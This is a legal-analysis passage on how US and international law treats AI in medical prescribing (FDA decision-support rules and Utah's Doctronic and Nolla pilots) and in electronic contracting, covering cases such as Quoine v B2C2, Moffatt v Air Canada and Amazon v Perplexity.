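In the United States, makers of legal software mainly face state licensing laws, while makers of medical software also face a federal law on medical devices. Device law regulates products and licensing law regulates people, so a company that escapes one by how it describes its software can still fall under the other.

The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, defines a device as almost any product, apart from a drug, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This can include software. Makers of riskier devices have to give the FDA evidence before selling them. Because the definition depends on intended use, a company's advertisements can affect whether its software counts as a device.

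Every state forbids practising medicine without a licence, and practising medicine usually means diagnosing, treating or prescribing. General health information falls outside these laws, but it is about as hard to separate from medical practice as legal information is from legal advice. A licence requires a medical degree, supervised training and passing exam scores, so a program cannot get one however well it performs.

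Authorisation as a medical device does not license software to practise medicine. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a specialist looking at the image. Device law can therefore allow software to reach a medical conclusion alone. But IDx-DR's result only indicates whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and the authorisation gave the program no right to treat anyone.

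### The four conditions for a clinician's tool

Some medical software is exempt from device law. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed certain "clinical decision support" programs from the definition of a device. A program must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns from a device such as a heart monitor.
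2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", in the wording that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on a recommendation when deciding about an individual patient.

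Congress accepted the claim that medical software is a mere tool, but only for software used by a professional who can check it. In the Nippon case, OpenAI makes the same claim about ChatGPT without that condition. Once Dela Torre stopped listening to her lawyer, she had no professional to check ChatGPT's answers.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to modern AI, because "the basis" of a recommendation could mean either the facts and medical sources that support it or the process by which the software reached it. A language model that recommends a drug and quotes the relevant guideline provides a basis in the first sense. But its answer comes from billions of numerical operations, which nobody can explain in a form a busy doctor could follow. The justification a model writes may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

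The FDA's guidance is closer to the first reading. It asks makers to explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data and methods it is based on, how well it performed in testing, and which patient information was missing. This seems right, because a doctor who can confirm that the guideline supports the drug, and that the patient has no condition that rules it out, can decide without knowing how the model reached its recommendation.

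The larger difficulty is that doctors may not check the software's recommendations at all. People tend to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias, the term used in the title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA warned in 2022 that the problem is worse when a decision is urgent and there is no time to consider other information. Under the statute, the exemption depends on whether the software enables a review and what the maker intends, so a program can be exempt even if its users accept every recommendation without reviewing it. The FTC's staff had a similar problem with soundboard agents, who could interrupt a recording but did not necessarily do so.

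### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a new final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were not in the statute.

One of those conditions concerned software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. In 2022 the FDA took the view that a program had to offer the professional several options, because one specific answer looked more like a directive than support. The agency will now ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend only one option when only one is clinically appropriate, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Adding worse treatments to the list would hardly help a doctor in that situation.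 But the software has to determine that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has less reason to think of another.

The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. The rule remains in place even if the FDA promises not to enforce it, and the FDA could withdraw that promise, as the FTC's staff withdrew the soundboard exemption. While the promise stands, companies face fairly little risk, because private parties cannot sue to enforce the Act.

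### The same model offered to a doctor and to a patient

Suppose a company trains a model to recommend drugs for high blood pressure. The user types in the patient's age, readings, other illnesses and current medicines. The model recommends lisinopril, quotes the guideline it relied on, and warns that the user entered no recent kidney test, which matters because the drug can harm the kidneys.

The company first sells the model to doctors. The user types in all the data, so the model analyses no images or signals. It uses medical information and makes a recommendation to a professional, who can read the guideline and order the kidney test. The model meets all four conditions, so it is not a device. The doctor decides what to prescribe under their own licence, so licensing law poses little risk to the company.

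The company then puts the same model in an app for patients. The app still meets the first two conditions but not the other two, because those refer to a health care professional. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". The company may therefore need the FDA's permission before launch, unless the app is a low-risk kind that the FDA chooses not to regulate. The company also faces a new licensing question, because nobody with a licence is involved. If the app sends a prescription to a pharmacy, the company will find it very hard to argue that the app only provides information.

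The model does the same calculations in both products. If the company connected the doctors' version to a heart monitor and had it analyse the signal, that version would fail the first condition, even though a doctor would still check every recommendation. So the exemption depends partly on mechanism, since it excludes certain kinds of input, and partly on who uses the software.

One reason to base a rule on the user is that a doctor is more likely than a patient to know why a missing kidney test matters, and a state board can discipline a doctor who ignores it. The rule can still look arbitrary, because a patient who has managed high blood pressure for twenty years may read the guideline more carefully than a doctor with ten minutes for the appointment. The rule's weakness is that doctors and patients can use the same general chatbot. The chatbot's maker can say it did not intend the product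 for medical decisions, and the argument is then about intended use instead of the four conditions.

### A federal bill that would let AI prescribe

An AI system could also act as a medical practitioner, with no doctor making the decision. But federal law allows pharmacists to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress by Representative David Schweikert, would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device.

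This is a careful treat-as-human claim in legislative form. The AI would count as a practitioner only under this rule, after satisfying both federal and state law, and would not be a person or a doctor for any other purpose. The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023) contained the same wording and did not pass. OurCongress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the 2025 bill's referral to a House committee as its latest action, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

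### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah did not wait for Congress. Its legislature created an AI office in 2024 that can agree with a company to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product, for a limited and supervised period, as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up from New York whose chatbot answers health questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

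1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If medical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy one for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

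The program covers about 190 drugs and no controlled substances. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low risk. The list includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide.

Doctronic's proposal describes its software as both a tool and a practitioner. It calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", which suggests a tool taking over paperwork. It also says the software's questions mirror the "clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". These descriptions are compatible, because doctors do a lot of routine work. But if renewals were only administrative, Doctronic would not have needed Utah to suspend its licensing laws.

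Under the agreement, the licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice over these renewals. The software must meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider, but it does not have to give patients access to their medical records. The division also promises not to act against a doctor who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deals with the patient. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides independently.

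Having a licensed doctor's name on every prescription probably helps meet the federal rule that a licensed practitioner must order the drug, but only in form, because the named doctor may not have seen the case. The AI does the doctor's job while still being described as a tool in the paperwork.

The agreement does not waive anyone's right to sue. Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has acknowledged liability for problems the software causes, and the company says its malpractice policy covers AI. Mello notes that courts have not decided how such liability should work, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to them.

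### How good the evidence on renewals is

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which Matt Pavelle, its chief executive, co-wrote. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%. These figures are impressive, but urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewing a prescription requires judging whether it is still safe.

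The pilot's own results are more relevant. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers its first five months, when doctors still reviewed each renewal before it went out. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

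The 97% figure is generous, because a renewal counts as appropriate even if one doctor was unwilling to approve it. A bigger limitation is that this stage covers only 250 patients, so it can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80. After a further 1,000 cases with no dangerous renewals, that upper limit would fall to about 1 in 400, which would still be worrying for a blood thinner that thousands of people take.

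On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The pilot continued despite the letter, which eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

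In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's electronic health record before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of the record against the information that doctors across the country routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This functional equivalence test sets a lower standard than it might appear to. Doctors often renew without much information because they are short of time, a constraint that doesn't apply to software. But requiring more of the software than of doctors could leave some patients without their medicine, which is also dangerous.

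### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's software makes its own assessment of the patient, whereas Doctronic's relies on a diagnosis that a human already made. Nolla's pilot began in Utah in October 2026 and lets adults with mild to moderate acne get a first prescription for a cream or other topical treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app that photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates an "acne severity score". The app refers severe cases to a doctor. It can only choose from a preapproved set of treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

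In both pilots, doctors check less as the number of patients grows:

| Doctors' review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

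Sunil describes Nolla's second stage slightly differently, as covering the first 500 prescriptions.

The first stage is similar to decision support, because a doctor approves each recommendation. By the last stage, most patients receive a drug that no doctor has considered for them. The savings also come in the last stage, because when doctors review one renewal in twenty, the number of prescriptions no longer depends much on how many doctors the company employs.

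Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A wrong acne cream will rarely do lasting harm, so acne may be a sensible place to begin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. A company that sells a program as a mere tool usually wants such a disclaimer.

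Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether the FDA reviewed it before the launch, and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all. The decision-support exemption is very unlikely to help Nolla, because the app gives its result to patients, and in the later stages no professional reviews it beforehand. The app also analyses photographs for a medical purpose, which probably fails the exemption's first condition.

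Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the renewal pilot that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to a doctor's. His description overstates the permission Doctronic received, which was a temporary exemption from licensing that Utah can end at any time for any reason. It also implies more oversight than there was, since a licence comes with examinations and a board that can discipline its holder, and Utah's medical board did not get to approve Doctronic in that way.

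According to the Utah Department of Commerce, another pilot allows Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines, with immediate referral to a human if the software detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Mello worries about scope creep, in which officials approve one narrow use and soon find they have admitted much more AI than they planned. Utah's move from renewals in January to first prescriptions in October gives her concern some support, although the state negotiated each agreement separately.

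### Laws that keep the practitioner human

California and Illinois have taken the opposite approach, though their laws cover different things. California's law concerns professional titles. For decades the state has prohibited people from falsely claiming to be a doctor or nurse, but those rules covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). A company could argue that they did not apply to a chatbot that called itself a nurse.

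The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, applies the ban on terms that falsely imply a health care licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them in its advertising or "functionality". Because the duty falls on the company, it cannot defend itself by arguing that its chatbot is not a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) adds that these companies come under the same oversight and enforcement as other violators.

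Under California's AB 489, a company breaks the law if its chatbot introduces itself as a nurse, but the chatbot can give the same medical advice without a title. The FTC's order against DoNotPay similarly regulated the company's "robot lawyer" slogan but not the documents it produced. California's licensing boards may now have to decide questions such as whether a name like "Doctronic" implies a doctor.

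Illinois regulates therapy as a service. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, aims to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the bill that became the Act, no "individual, corporation, or entity" may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person would not help it here, because the bill expressly covers corporations that offer AI therapy.

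Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for administrative work and for support such as note-keeping. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk with clients in their place, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. These rules are stricter than the federal exemption for decision support, which depends mainly on whether the professional can check a recommendation. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

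The strongest objection to the Illinois law is that it applies however well the software works. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial design somewhat favoured the chatbot, because the waiting-list group received nothing and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety. But even if the FDA approved a later version, a company apparently still could not offer it as therapy in Illinois without a licensed therapist.

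The law also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a company could avoid regulation by selling a similar chatbot as a wellness companion.

### Chatbots that say they are licensed

Some companies' chatbots have claimed to be licensed. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots on such platforms impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. Pennsylvania went further and sued Character.AI.

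A chatbot that claims a false licence is probably the easiest case for a state, which can point to the licence number without having to decide whether a sympathetic conversation amounts to medical practice. That question would be difficult, since friends also ask each other about symptoms. New York's bill on chatbots that act as professionals would make enforcement easier still, because it would cover the advice even when the chatbot claims no licence.

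Character.AI displays notices that its characters are fictional, so a company in its position can argue that no reasonable user believes the claim. Whether people do believe it can be tested, and there is some evidence on how people judge medical answers from AI.

Shekar and colleagues, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers. A language model had generated the rest, which physicians then sorted into accurate and inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about equally trustworthy. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

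In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same medical advice and told them that it came from a human physician, an AI system, or a physician using AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI was involved.

These experiments suggest that people trust AI answers as they would a doctor's when they do not know the source, and somewhat less when they do. This supports laws like AB 489, since a false title hides the information that would make people more cautious. But both experiments used written answers to other people's problems. Someone who has confided in the same character every night for months, and is then told it is a licensed psychiatrist, might respond differently to a notice at the top of the screen.

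## Signatures, contracts and promises made by software

Most claims of functional equivalence come from companies already in a dispute, but in electronic commerce, lawmakers wrote the equivalence into law in advance. Since the 1990s, they have given electronic signatures and automated purchases much the same legal effect as paper ones, and the same rules now apply when someone's AI agent buys the wrong thing.

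### How a typed name came to count as a signature

Many older laws require a signature or a written document, so it was unclear whether people could make the same deals by computer. In June 1996 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce to remove that doubt. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it favourably when revising their own laws.

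UNCITRAL's guide for legislators calls the Model Law's method the "functional-equivalent" approach. The drafters identified the purpose of each paper requirement and accepted any electronic method that achieves it. A handwritten signature identifies the signer, shows that they took part personally, and connects them with the contents of the document. On some documents it also shows other things, such as that someone was in a certain place at a certain time. Article 7 requires only that the electronic method identify the person, indicate that they approve the contents, and be as reliable as is appropriate for the purpose. A typed name at the end of an email could be reliable enough for ordering office chairs but not for selling a factory.

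In the robocall disputes, the company chooses which functions to compare. Larkfield, the hypothetical insurance seller, would point out that its AI voice listens and answers, but omit that a human caller can hold only one conversation at a time. UNCITRAL chose its functions before any dispute arose and made reliability a condition of every signature, so a company can argue that its method passes this test but cannot choose what the test measures.

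A legislature can also name the technology it will accept. Utah did this in 1995 with a law for signatures based on public-key cryptography, which it repealed in 2006. In a later paper on electronic signatures, UNCITRAL calls this the technology-specific approach and contrasts it with a "minimalist" one, which gives at least some legal status to any technology that performs the right functions reliably. A "two-tiered" law combines the two by recognising all methods but giving greater legal effect to approved ones.

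Under Article 13 of the Model Law, a message counts as a person's own if it came from a system that they, or someone acting for them, programmed to operate automatically. The guide warns legislators not to read this as giving computers rights or duties. The automatic message has the same legal effect as one typed by hand, but the person who set up the system remains responsible for it.

### Contracts that no person reads

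The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model state law drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, but such a program is not an agent in the legal sense. The official commentary calls it a tool of whoever uses it.

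Under Section 14, as reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when a customer clicks a button knowing that the shop's system will then complete the sale. A contract normally requires intent, which a checkout program presumably lacks, but according to the commentary the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

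Under Section 9, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, such as by showing that a password system worked. According to the commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. Section 10 lets an individual customer cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a seller's system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The customer must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

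Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines electronic agents in nearly the same words, as OpenJurist shows. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect *solely* because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person concerned. TinyFish, which quotes the clause, notes that the Act never explains what makes a machine's action attributable to someone. To decide that, a court has to turn to other law, usually the state's version of UETA.

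UETA's drafters assumed that programs work only within preset instructions. But they foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. This was sensible in 1999, but it means the Act doesn't answer the hardest questions about current AI agents.

### A shopping agent that buys the wrong battery

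Suppose Priya tells her AI agent to buy an 18-volt battery for her cordless drill for less than $60. The agent visits a hardware shop's website, clicks "I agree" beneath the shop's terms and pays $54 for a 12-volt battery, which does not fit. The terms rule out refunds on opened batteries and send all disputes to private arbitration.

There is almost certainly a contract. The shop's checkout system and Priya's agent are both electronic agents, and under section 14 they can form a contract even if nobody at either end looked at the order. The purchase is probably Priya's own under section 9, because she chose the software and told it to shop for her. The commentary states the general rule that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results.

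Section 10 is unlikely to help Priya. Its right to cancel covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but here her own agent made the error. The checkout page also asked for confirmation, which gave the agent a chance to correct the order. Ordinary contract law would then apply. It usually excuses a one-sided mistake only if the other party caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. The shop had no reason to suspect that an order for one battery was a mistake. Priya would have a better argument if the agent had ordered 540.

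The arbitration clause is less certain to bind Priya. An electronic signature requires an intent to sign, and NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent* stresses that clicking a button lacks the "solemnity" of signing a paper. Courts therefore often ask whether a website gave the customer reasonable notice of its terms. Priya never saw the page, but the shop would answer that her agent did, and that a customer who sends software to shop for her should not have fewer obligations than one who shops herself. This seems the better argument if the terms were clearly displayed, but a court might be more reluctant to enforce a surprising term that even a careful human shopper would have missed.

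If Priya had sent a human assistant, the shop could usually have held her to any purchase she appeared to have authorised. If the assistant had gone beyond both real and apparent authority, Priya would not have had to pay, and the shop could have sued the assistant. Nobody can sue the software, so the loss falls on Priya or the shop. Priya might try to recover her $54 from the company that supplies the software, but its terms of service probably limit such claims. Courts have also only begun to consider when a vendor counts as its customer's legal agent, mainly in cases about hiring software.

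### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew, for example when one side takes advantage of the other's mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply such a rule to two automated systems in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own program. In April 2017 Quoine neglected to update part of its system after changing some passwords, and the exchange lost access to outside market prices. Its software wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer having enough security for their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether from B2C2's program to close their positions. Because B2C2's program had too little market data, it sold at a fallback price its programmer had entered in advance, 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin,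 so B2C2 received about 250 times what its ether was worth. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it. The majority held that a program that always gives the same output for the same input has no knowledge of its own, so a court should look at what its programmer knew, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. The programmer had set the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen these events or tried to exploit anyone's mistake. The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error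 at once.

The majority's approach is workable when one person wrote the rule that set the price. It works badly for an agent built on a language model, because the people who trained the model work for another company and know nothing about the transaction. Suppose a shop lists a $540 saw at $5.40 by accident, and Priya's agent works out that the price is an error and buys forty. If Priya had done this herself, a court would probably let the shop cancel. But she didn't know about the error, and neither did anyone at the company that made the agent, though the agent's logs might contain a sentence noting that the price looked like a mistake. If only human knowledge counts, people would be better off exploiting errors through software than in person. A court could avoid this by asking what Priya would have known if she had made the purchase herself, which is close to Lord Mance's test.

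In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers AI as well as simpler programs. It confirms that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions, and if they have not, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. In general, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. That rule would help Priya with an order for 540 batteries but not with an order for one. The Model Law would bind courts only in countries that enact it. UNCITRAL (2026) describes work on consolidating its existing electronic commerce texts into one.

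### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies also make statements through software, and customers rely on them. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with that policy.

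Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot "is a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

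Air Canada's argument is probably the most ambitious in any of these disputes, because it treated the chatbot as more independent than a human employee. An airline is ordinarily responsible when its staff carelessly mislead a customer, so Air Canada needed the chatbot to have its own legal responsibility, even though the chatbot had no means of paying anyone. A company in that position would benefit from its chatbot's sales without paying for the chatbot's mistakes.

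The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, less than the C$880 he had claimed, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise. Another company might therefore avoid liability, even if its chatbot misled a customer just as badly, by proving that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and that errors were rare. A customer who can prove an actual contract, as under UETA, is in a stronger position.

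### Statutes that forbid the defence

Two US states have passed laws that bar companies from blaming their software for legal violations. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. Lawmakers did not have to decide whether a chatbot is a tool, an agent or something like an employee, because the company's liability is the same in every case.

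California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to any civil suit against someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Neither statute makes a company liable for everything its AI does. In California, an airline in Air Canada's position could not argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a customer would still have to prove carelessness. OpenAI's main defence in the Nippon case would also still be available under such a law, because it doesn't depend on ChatGPT having acted independently. OpenAI argues that software cannot have the intent that the interference claim requires. The statutes stop a company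 from blaming its software, but not from blaming its customer, as Perplexity did when Amazon sued it.

### Whose visit it is when an AI agent shops

Priya's example assumed that the shop would let her agent in. Amazon does not want outside AI agents in its store unless their makers follow its conditions. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can log into a user's accounts and shop there. As Educated Guesswork explains, such an agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a human visitor, so it works whether or not the website's owner wants it.

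Before Perplexity released its assistant Comet, Amazon told it that its AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, without the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking "affirmative steps to conceal its agentic activities". A few days later, Amazon sued under a California law and the similar Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

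Users of Perplexity's assistant, Comet, had given it permission to use their Amazon accounts, and the question was whether that was enough when Amazon objected. A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, favoured Amazon. The court held that Facebook could shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 the trial judge followed that decision and barred Comet from Amazon's store, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later.

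Perplexity described its AI assistant differently in public and in court. In a company post quoted by Payments Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's right "to hire labor", such as an assistant who shops for them, which is a treat-as-human claim. In court it made a mere-tool claim, comparing the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address. The comparison with an employee is warmer, but it would have been risky in court. Unlike a browser, an employee sent to a shop is a visitor, and the shop can turn them away.

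Amazon compared the assistant to food delivery apps, which do business with restaurants openly and only if the restaurants agree, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report reproduced by Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how agentic AI fits into such laws. The judges reasoned in these steps, which SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* set out:

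1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and this means a person, including a corporation.
2. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot access anything in the legal sense.
3. Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity receives screenshots from the user's browser and sends the assistant instructions, but this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers.
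4. The user is therefore the one who enters, with the assistant's help.

Step 2 resembles OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person. But in step 3 the judges asked whether the company behind the software had done the forbidden act through it, a question OpenAI's slogan does not address. They resolved doubts against liability because the CFAA is a criminal statute, and they worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who had helped Perplexity gain access.

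The court held that Perplexity probably had not entered, so it never had to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides the website's refusal. *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does enter. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a company could control its agent enough to count as the one entering.

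Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) criticises making the legal result depend on where the software runs. Comet runs on the user's own computer, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT agent runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. Two people could ask their agents for the same toilet paper and get different legal results because of a design choice neither knows about. Wu would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission, unless the website shows that the agent's company was using the visit for its own ends, such as collecting data.

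This better matches what users care about, but it would be harder to apply. Amazon cannot see a user's instructions, so it would often have to sue to learn whose purpose the agent was serving. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest during the lawsuit. That is expensive, but probably less troubling than a rule under which companies can gain or lose protection by moving the same program to a different computer.

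If the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon may be able to sue the user. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and points to a footnote in which the court preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. According to Techdirt, fear of a public backlash may be all that stops a company like Amazon from pursuing its customers. Wu notes that Amazon's terms already let it close customers' accounts, but that nothing in the record suggests it has done so because they used the assistant.

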